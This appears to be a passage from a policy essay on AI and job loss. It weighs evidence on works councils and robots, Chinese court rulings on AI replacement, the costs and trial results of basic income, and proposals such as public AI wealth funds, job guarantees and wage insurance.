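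In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched production workers in these plants with similar workers in plants that had no robots but were in the same industry and had the same works council status. The resulting sample had 17,721 workers in 718 plants. They then measured how robots changed workers' careers, separately for plants with and without a council, and compared the two effects.

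| Effect of a plant's first robots | With a works council | Without a works council |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying at the plant | About 4 points higher | No clear change |
| Chance of having any job after three years | No clear change | About 1 point lower |
| The same for workers aged 55 and over | Little change | About 3 points lower |
| Pay in the jobs easiest to automate | No cut | About 3.5% lower |

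In a plant with 1,000 production workers, four percentage points means 40 more of them stay. ZEW, the German research institute that published the study, confirms the figure for pay in its summary, *Technologisation*. Councils can prevent some pay cuts without bargaining over wages, because they influence which pay grade a worker is in.

Plants with councils bought better robots, and no fewer of them. They also trained more of their staff, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. This agrees with Acemoglu and Johnson's view that workers with more power can steer companies away from so-so automation. It also counts against the fear that giving workers a say must slow technology down.

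This is the best evidence that different rules change what the same technology does to workers. But employees choose whether to elect a council, and plants with councils tend to be larger and more productive, so some unmeasured difference could explain part of the result. The study also includes only people who had already worked at the plant for two years. If a council protected them by persuading managers to hire fewer newcomers, the people who weren't hired wouldn't appear in the data.

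The benefit disappeared where employers had trouble finding staff, because they wanted to keep their workers anyway. Under the mass unemployment Hinton expects, employers could replace people easily, so a council would matter more. Its job would also be much harder, since it would have to protect most of the workforce from AI instead of helping a few welders find other work in the same plant.

### Do worker protections help with AI?

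There is much less evidence on AI. The Danish study of chatbots found almost no effect on pay or hours, in a country where collective agreements cover about four fifths of employees. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, so job protection is not a good explanation for this result. Denmark instead protects workers' incomes with generous unemployment insurance, which makes losing a job less painful but doesn't prevent it.

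Sweden has stricter rules on dismissal than the United States, yet employment has weakened there too for young people in occupations exposed to AI, mostly because companies hired fewer of them. The same has happened in the United States, where employers can usually dismiss staff at will, so strict dismissal laws can't be the main reason why beginners are affected first.

Some unions and governments have made rules specifically about AI or automation. Since 2021, a German works council that has to assess an AI system can call in an outside expert without first proving that it needs one. In Las Vegas, the Culinary Workers Union won contracts in 2023 that pay workers who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 for each year of service. If a machine replaced a cook with ten years' service and saved the casino $30,000 a year, the casino would recover the cook's $20,000 payment in eight months, so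 the payment would help the cook but probably wouldn't save the job.

Even very strong unions often negotiate how jobs are cut rather than whether they are cut. In December 2024, Volkswagen and its workers' representatives agreed to cut more than 35,000 German jobs by 2030 without compulsory layoffs. The company also planned to take on 600 apprentices a year instead of 1,400. Weak sales and the move to electric cars led to the cuts, not AI. But an office employer with too many letter writers could reach a similar agreement. Its current letter writers would keep their jobs, and much of the loss would fall on the next generation, who would find fewer openings.

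### China

China's heavy use of robots and AI suggests that private ownership is not the main problem. The state owns much more there than in the United States, including the land in cities, the largest banks and most of the energy industry, and it directs a great deal of investment. Yet Chinese factories install more than half of the world's new industrial robots. By the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers above a modest size had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

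Robots seem to have hurt Chinese workers too. Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang found in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (2022) that workers in places with more robots were less likely to have a job and earned less per hour. China's extensive state ownership evidently didn't prevent the kind of losses Acemoglu and Restrepo found in the United States.

Unemployment among young people in Chinese cities is very high. The table combines figures from Cheng's *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026) and TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). The rates by age group exclude students.

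| Urban unemployment rate | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 16–24 | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| Ages 25–29 | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Ages 30–59 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Everyone | 5.3% | 5.1% |

A property slump and record numbers of graduates explain China's high youth unemployment better than AI does. Young people are doing badly while older workers are hardly affected, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners. But the unemployment rate for ages 16 to 24 was also 18.9% in August 2025 and 17.3% that October, so it barely changed in a year when AI improved enormously. It was already above 20% in the spring of 2023, by an older method that included students. The overall rate averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of 2026, the same as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

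Court rulings have given Chinese workers some protection that most Americans lack. A man named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month checking the output of AI models for a technology company in Hangzhou. The company gave his work to AI and offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, which he thought too little.

Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the court ruled that AI replacement did not qualify, unlike a merger or relocation, and that the lower post was not a reasonable offer. The dismissal was therefore unlawful. A Beijing arbitration panel had earlier found it unlawful to dismiss a man who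 collected map data. It reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and couldn't make its employee bear the risk.

This reasoning puts part of the cost of automation on the company that gains from it, which is close to what Hinton wants. Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) called it a significant precedent, though Chinese courts don't have to follow each other's decisions as strictly as American ones do.

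But Zhou sought more compensation, not his old job. The company had offered him about 12 and a half months' pay. If AI did his work for almost nothing, the company could pay him twice that amount and recover it in saved wages within 25 months. An employer can also wait for a worker's first fixed-term contract to end, or hire fewer people. According to *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026), workers remain exposed despite the rulings because the country's leaders are pushing companies to adopt AI in a weak economy.

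The State Council, China's cabinet, tried to reconcile these aims in guidelines published on 23 October 2026. Under the guidelines, companies should introduce AI first where work is dangerous or staff are scarce, and officials should manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in industries that employ many people, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The guidelines also call for assessments of the risk to jobs, better unemployment support and changes to how income is distributed.

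Few Western governments have gone as far as proposing to slow AI in particular industries. But the guidelines only encourage companies to warn staff before a large AI project, and they are too recent to have had a measurable effect. Local officials who want fast growth may also be reluctant to hold back the companies that provide it.

Yicai also quoted Wang Song, an economics lecturer at the Communist Party's main training school. He blamed lagging wages in earlier industrial revolutions on the "production relations" around technology, meaning who owns it and who works for whom, rather than on the technology itself. Hinton makes almost exactly the same claim, but Wang trains officials in a country that calls itself socialist, and if both are right, China's production relations need changing too.

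### What these comparisons can't test

China's economy has many features of capitalism. The government usually estimates that private companies provide more than 80% of urban jobs. People work for wages, companies compete for customers, and state-owned firms can lose business to private ones. Chinese workers also can't form independent unions, so public ownership there doesn't give employees much bargaining power.

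Germany has the opposite combination, with mostly private owners and workers who can sometimes oppose a dismissal. Profit-seeking companies there bought robots both for plants with works councils and for plants without them, but workers fared differently in the two kinds of plant. The German evidence therefore supports Hinton's call for better regulation more than it supports his blaming capitalism as a whole.

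No country has tried modern AI in an economy without markets or wages. The Soviet Union announced in 1930 that it had abolished unemployment, and for decades its factories kept more workers than they needed. A Soviet health service might have kept all five letter writers after four of them had nothing left to do. That would have prevented the unemployment Hinton fears, but the service would have been paying four people it didn't need, who could have been doing something useful.

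## Would income without jobs solve the problem?

A basic income would pay the four unneeded letter writers without requiring them to work. Hinton thinks people will need such payments, but he doesn't think the payments will make up for losing a job.

### Needed but not enough

In May 2024 Hinton told BBC Newsnight that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had advised them a basic income "was a good idea". He was worried about inequality because he expected the gains from AI to go to the rich and not to the people who lost their jobs. The Namibian's *We’ll need universal basic income* reprinted the BBC's report, and TechSpot covered the same interview, but both rely on Hinton's own account of the advice.

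In June 2025 Hinton called a basic income "a good start" that "stops people starving", according to the transcript of The Diary Of A CEO. But he said that many people's dignity depends on their job and would suffer if they were paid the same money "just to sit around". At the end of the conversation he said that people who lost their jobs would not be happy even with a basic income, because they need to feel useful.

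Three months later he told the Financial Times that a basic income "won't deal with human dignity". This is consistent with what he had said earlier, because a payment can stop people starving and still leave them feeling useless, but his emphasis had shifted from the benefits of the money to its limits. Ma described him as dismissing the idea, which wrongly suggests that he had changed his mind.

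### What Altman has proposed

Hinton was criticising a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose view has changed more than Hinton's. In 2016 Altman announced a study of basic income and wrote that he was "fairly confident" some version of it would eventually exist "at a national scale". In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land. He estimated that the tax would pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

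In May 2024 Altman wondered whether people should receive "universal basic compute" instead, a share of a future AI system's computing power that they could use, sell or give away. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", because people need both money and some control over their future. This is quite close to Hinton's objection, and Altman said it two months before the Financial Times interview appeared.

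In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a public wealth fund to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reported. The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune that the paper also proposed shifting taxes from labour to capital. The paper did not specify a tax rate or the size of the fund. Altman called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

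In June, Altman told Senator Sanders that he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies, but couldn't support the 50% Sanders asked for (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*). Yet the tax Altman himself proposed in 2021 would eventually have given the public that much. If a company paid 2.5% of its value in shares every year, the public would receive about 22% of it in ten years and half in 27.

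### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has roughly 270 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the payments would take 62% of its revenue. Abolishing Social Security would free about $1.6 trillion, but the average retired worker gets around $2,000 a month from it and would lose half of that.

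The net cost is less than $3.24 trillion, because many people would pay for their own basic income. If the government financed it with an extra 15% tax on all income, someone with no other income would gain $12,000, someone earning $30,000 would gain $7,500, and someone earning $80,000 would pay as much as they received. A person earning $200,000 would lose $18,000. The tax would raise the full $3.24 trillion only if it covered $21.6 trillion of income, about two thirds of GDP, and if nobody earned less because of the tax.

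Hinton expects profits to rise, so they are the obvious thing to tax. American companies were earning $4.42 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, about $830 billion more than a year earlier. If the government had taken the whole increase, it could have paid each adult about $255 a month. A basic income of $1,000 a month would require 73% of all corporate profits, including those of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

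Even that would replace only a fifth of a $60,000 salary, and it is below the official 2025 poverty guideline of $15,650 for a person living alone. Paying only people who lose their jobs would be far cheaper. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 15 million workers over a decade, and paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $180 billion annually. But officials would have to decide whose job AI had taken, and people who found badly paid work would lose the payment.

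### The OpenResearch trial

Altman's 2016 project became the largest American experiment of its kind so far. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants lived in Illinois and Texas, in households with an average income of $29,000. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

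Recipients worked slightly less. According to OpenResearch's summary of the first version, *NBER Working Paper*, their hours fell by 1.3 to 1.4 a week, or about 16 minutes per working day, and the share working or looking for work fell by two percentage points. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The summary also reported that recipients' other income fell by $1,500 a year, which Vivalt and colleagues have since revised to about $2,000. Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group, so they were still about $9,400 better off.

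Recipients spent more, mostly on everyday goods and services, but were no more likely to complete a degree. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (2025), Krause, Rhodes and colleagues found that parents spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients went to hospital more often, but neither surveys nor blood tests showed any improvement in their physical health. Their stress fell only temporarily. Their general well-being was higher than the control group's in the first year, but then returned to the same level.

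This is good evidence that $1,000 a month doesn't make most people stop working. The fading well-being doesn't support Hinton's claim, which is about people who have cash and no chance of work. The trial instead compared people who had cash and a chance of work with people who had only the chance of work. At the start, 58% of the participants had a job, according to the US government's evidence review Pathways to Work, and most of the others lived among people who worked.

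The payments also lasted only three years. A sensible 30-year-old won't give up a career for that, so a lifelong payment might reduce work more. And since only 1,000 people received the money, the trial couldn't show whether landlords would raise rents if every tenant had an extra $1,000, or how people would respond to the taxes needed to fund the payments.

More trials of the same kind won't help much. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients, but only 30 pilots assigned people at random. *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* (Gibson, Hearty and Craig, 2020) searched research up to 2019 and found no study of a scheme that met the full definition of a basic income.

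### Do people need the job or only the money?

The psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied unemployment in the early 1930s in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, though the researchers had expected them to read more with so much free time. Men walked more slowly and had trouble saying how they had spent the day. Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay: a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a place in society and a reason to be active.

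The people of Marienthal were also desperately poor, so their apathy might have come from hunger. Later studies separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same German men as they lost and found jobs. Losing a job made the men much less satisfied with their lives, and the loss of income explained only a small part of it.

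An experiment in a refugee camp comes closest to Hinton's scenario, because the people there had almost no chance of ordinary work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh a simple paid job, gave others the same amount of money without a job, and compared both with a control group. The job improved well-being substantially more than the money did, and two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. Refugees who have fled violence are in a very different situation from unemployed accountants, but the experiment strongly supports Hinton's view that cash can't replace everything a job provides.

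Millions of retired people live without jobs and don't feel humiliated. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. These retirees became considerably more satisfied with their lives, even though they still had no job and their daily routines hardly changed. People who retired from a job showed no such improvement. The most likely explanation is that society expects people of working age to have jobs but doesn't expect it of pensioners, so much of the harm of unemployment came from being classed as unemployed.

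If so, mass unemployment might hurt each unemployed person less, because there would be less shame in it. Andrew Clark found some evidence of this in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003). Unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy if they lived in a region with high unemployment or had a partner who was also out of work. But the total harm could still be enormous, and expectations about work may take a generation to change.

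Money by itself can make people happier for years. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020) that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But most winners kept working, and any who stopped had chosen to, so the study offers little evidence about people whose employers no longer want them.

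Hinton is therefore right that a basic income wouldn't repair all the damage, but his claim that people without jobs won't be happy is too strong. He told Bartlett that people need to feel they are contributing something, and they can do that without a job, by coaching a football team or caring for a parent. Hinton himself retired at 75 and described himself to Bartlett as unemployed, yet he has been extremely busy since retiring. When Bartlett asked what he would tell his own children to do about job losses, he replied that they had enough money, so he evidently thinks money solves much of the problem.

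### Owning a share of the machines

A government can pay people from taxes or from publicly owned assets. The difference matters if AI shifts income from labour to capital. Suppose an economy produces $100 and labour's share falls from $60 to $45. A 15% tax on wages then raises $6.75 instead of $9, while a 15% stake in all capital brings in $8.25 instead of $6.

Alaska has done this with oil. Since 1976, it has put part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares and other assets and now holds more than $80 billion. Every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend since 1982. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Unlike the OpenResearch payments, the dividend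 is permanent and goes to everyone, so the result includes effects on the whole local economy. But the dividend is small, at $1,000 for 2025. The state spends most of what it withdraws from the fund on public services, and politicians decide each year how much is left for residents.

Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would apply the idea to AI. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales of more than $200 million. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could initially pay everyone in America just over $1,000 a year. The fund would need about $65 trillion to pay each adult $1,000 a month at the same 5% return.

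Even the smaller payment looks doubtful. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund couldn't sell its shares and would depend on dividends, and that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies don't make a profit. The public's half of the shares would have to yield $350 billion a year in dividends. Other shareholders would receive the same amount on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, almost ten times what Nvidia earned in the year to January 2025.

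The bill would also give the public voting power, which Sanders cares about at least as much as the money. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the shares to block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. It would have "sweeping influence" over the AI industry and the wider economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. Even so, the commission might not be able to protect many jobs. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with software makes that decision itself, and the commission could stop it only by telling AI companies not to sell the software, which would reduce the dividends.

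Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it. President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes, and said in June that he would discuss it with AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for it existed then. An act of July 2025 already provides a much smaller form of shared ownership, under which the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

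### Other remedies

Cash and dividends replace income, but other policies try to keep people in work.

| Remedy | What it provides | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Part of the lost pay | People need a purpose and company as well as money |
| Shared ownership | Part of the profits, and perhaps votes | AI companies make little profit |
| Wage insurance | Part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job | People find no job at all |
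| Shorter hours | A share of the remaining work for more people | AI leaves very little work to share |
| Job guarantee | Pay, a timetable and colleagues | The work is obviously pointless |
| Retraining | Access to a different job | There are too few different jobs |

**Shorter hours** work well when AI saves a little time. If it does a fifth of the work in an office of 100 people, they can all keep their jobs by moving to a four-day week, which OpenAI's paper suggests trying. If AI makes letter writers five times as productive, five of them could keep their jobs by working one day a week each. But the health service would save nothing if they kept their full pay, and they would need a basic income too if they received a fifth of it.

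A job guarantee answers Hinton's objection most directly. From 2020, Austria's employment service offered a paid job to everyone who had been unemployed for more than a year in the municipality that includes Marienthal. *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022), by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, found that the scheme raised participants' incomes and gave them several of the things on Jahoda's list, including a timetable, social contact and a shared purpose. Participants did useful work such as gardening and carpentry. It is less clear what a government would offer millions of former office workers if AI could do nearly all office work better than they could.

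**Retraining** works only if there are other jobs to train for. Andrea Nahles, who runs Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear, according to *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), written for the Basic Income Earth Network, which campaigns for a basic income. If she is right, Germany needs retraining much more than it needs a basic income. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has nevertheless said that basic income deserves serious consideration, and his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption. In Britain, the minister Jason Stockwood made a similar case, according to *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026).

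Nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, so it makes sense to scale the response to the losses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed roughly this in a June 2026 essay. According to *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026), he would begin with wage insurance and tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could add a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

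OpenAI's paper suggests safety nets that would expand automatically as conditions worsened. They would cost very little while unemployment is 4%, and Congress wouldn't have to agree on a new programme during a crisis. But Congress would have to choose the trigger carefully. A trigger based on the official unemployment rate might never be reached if many former clerks had given up looking for work.
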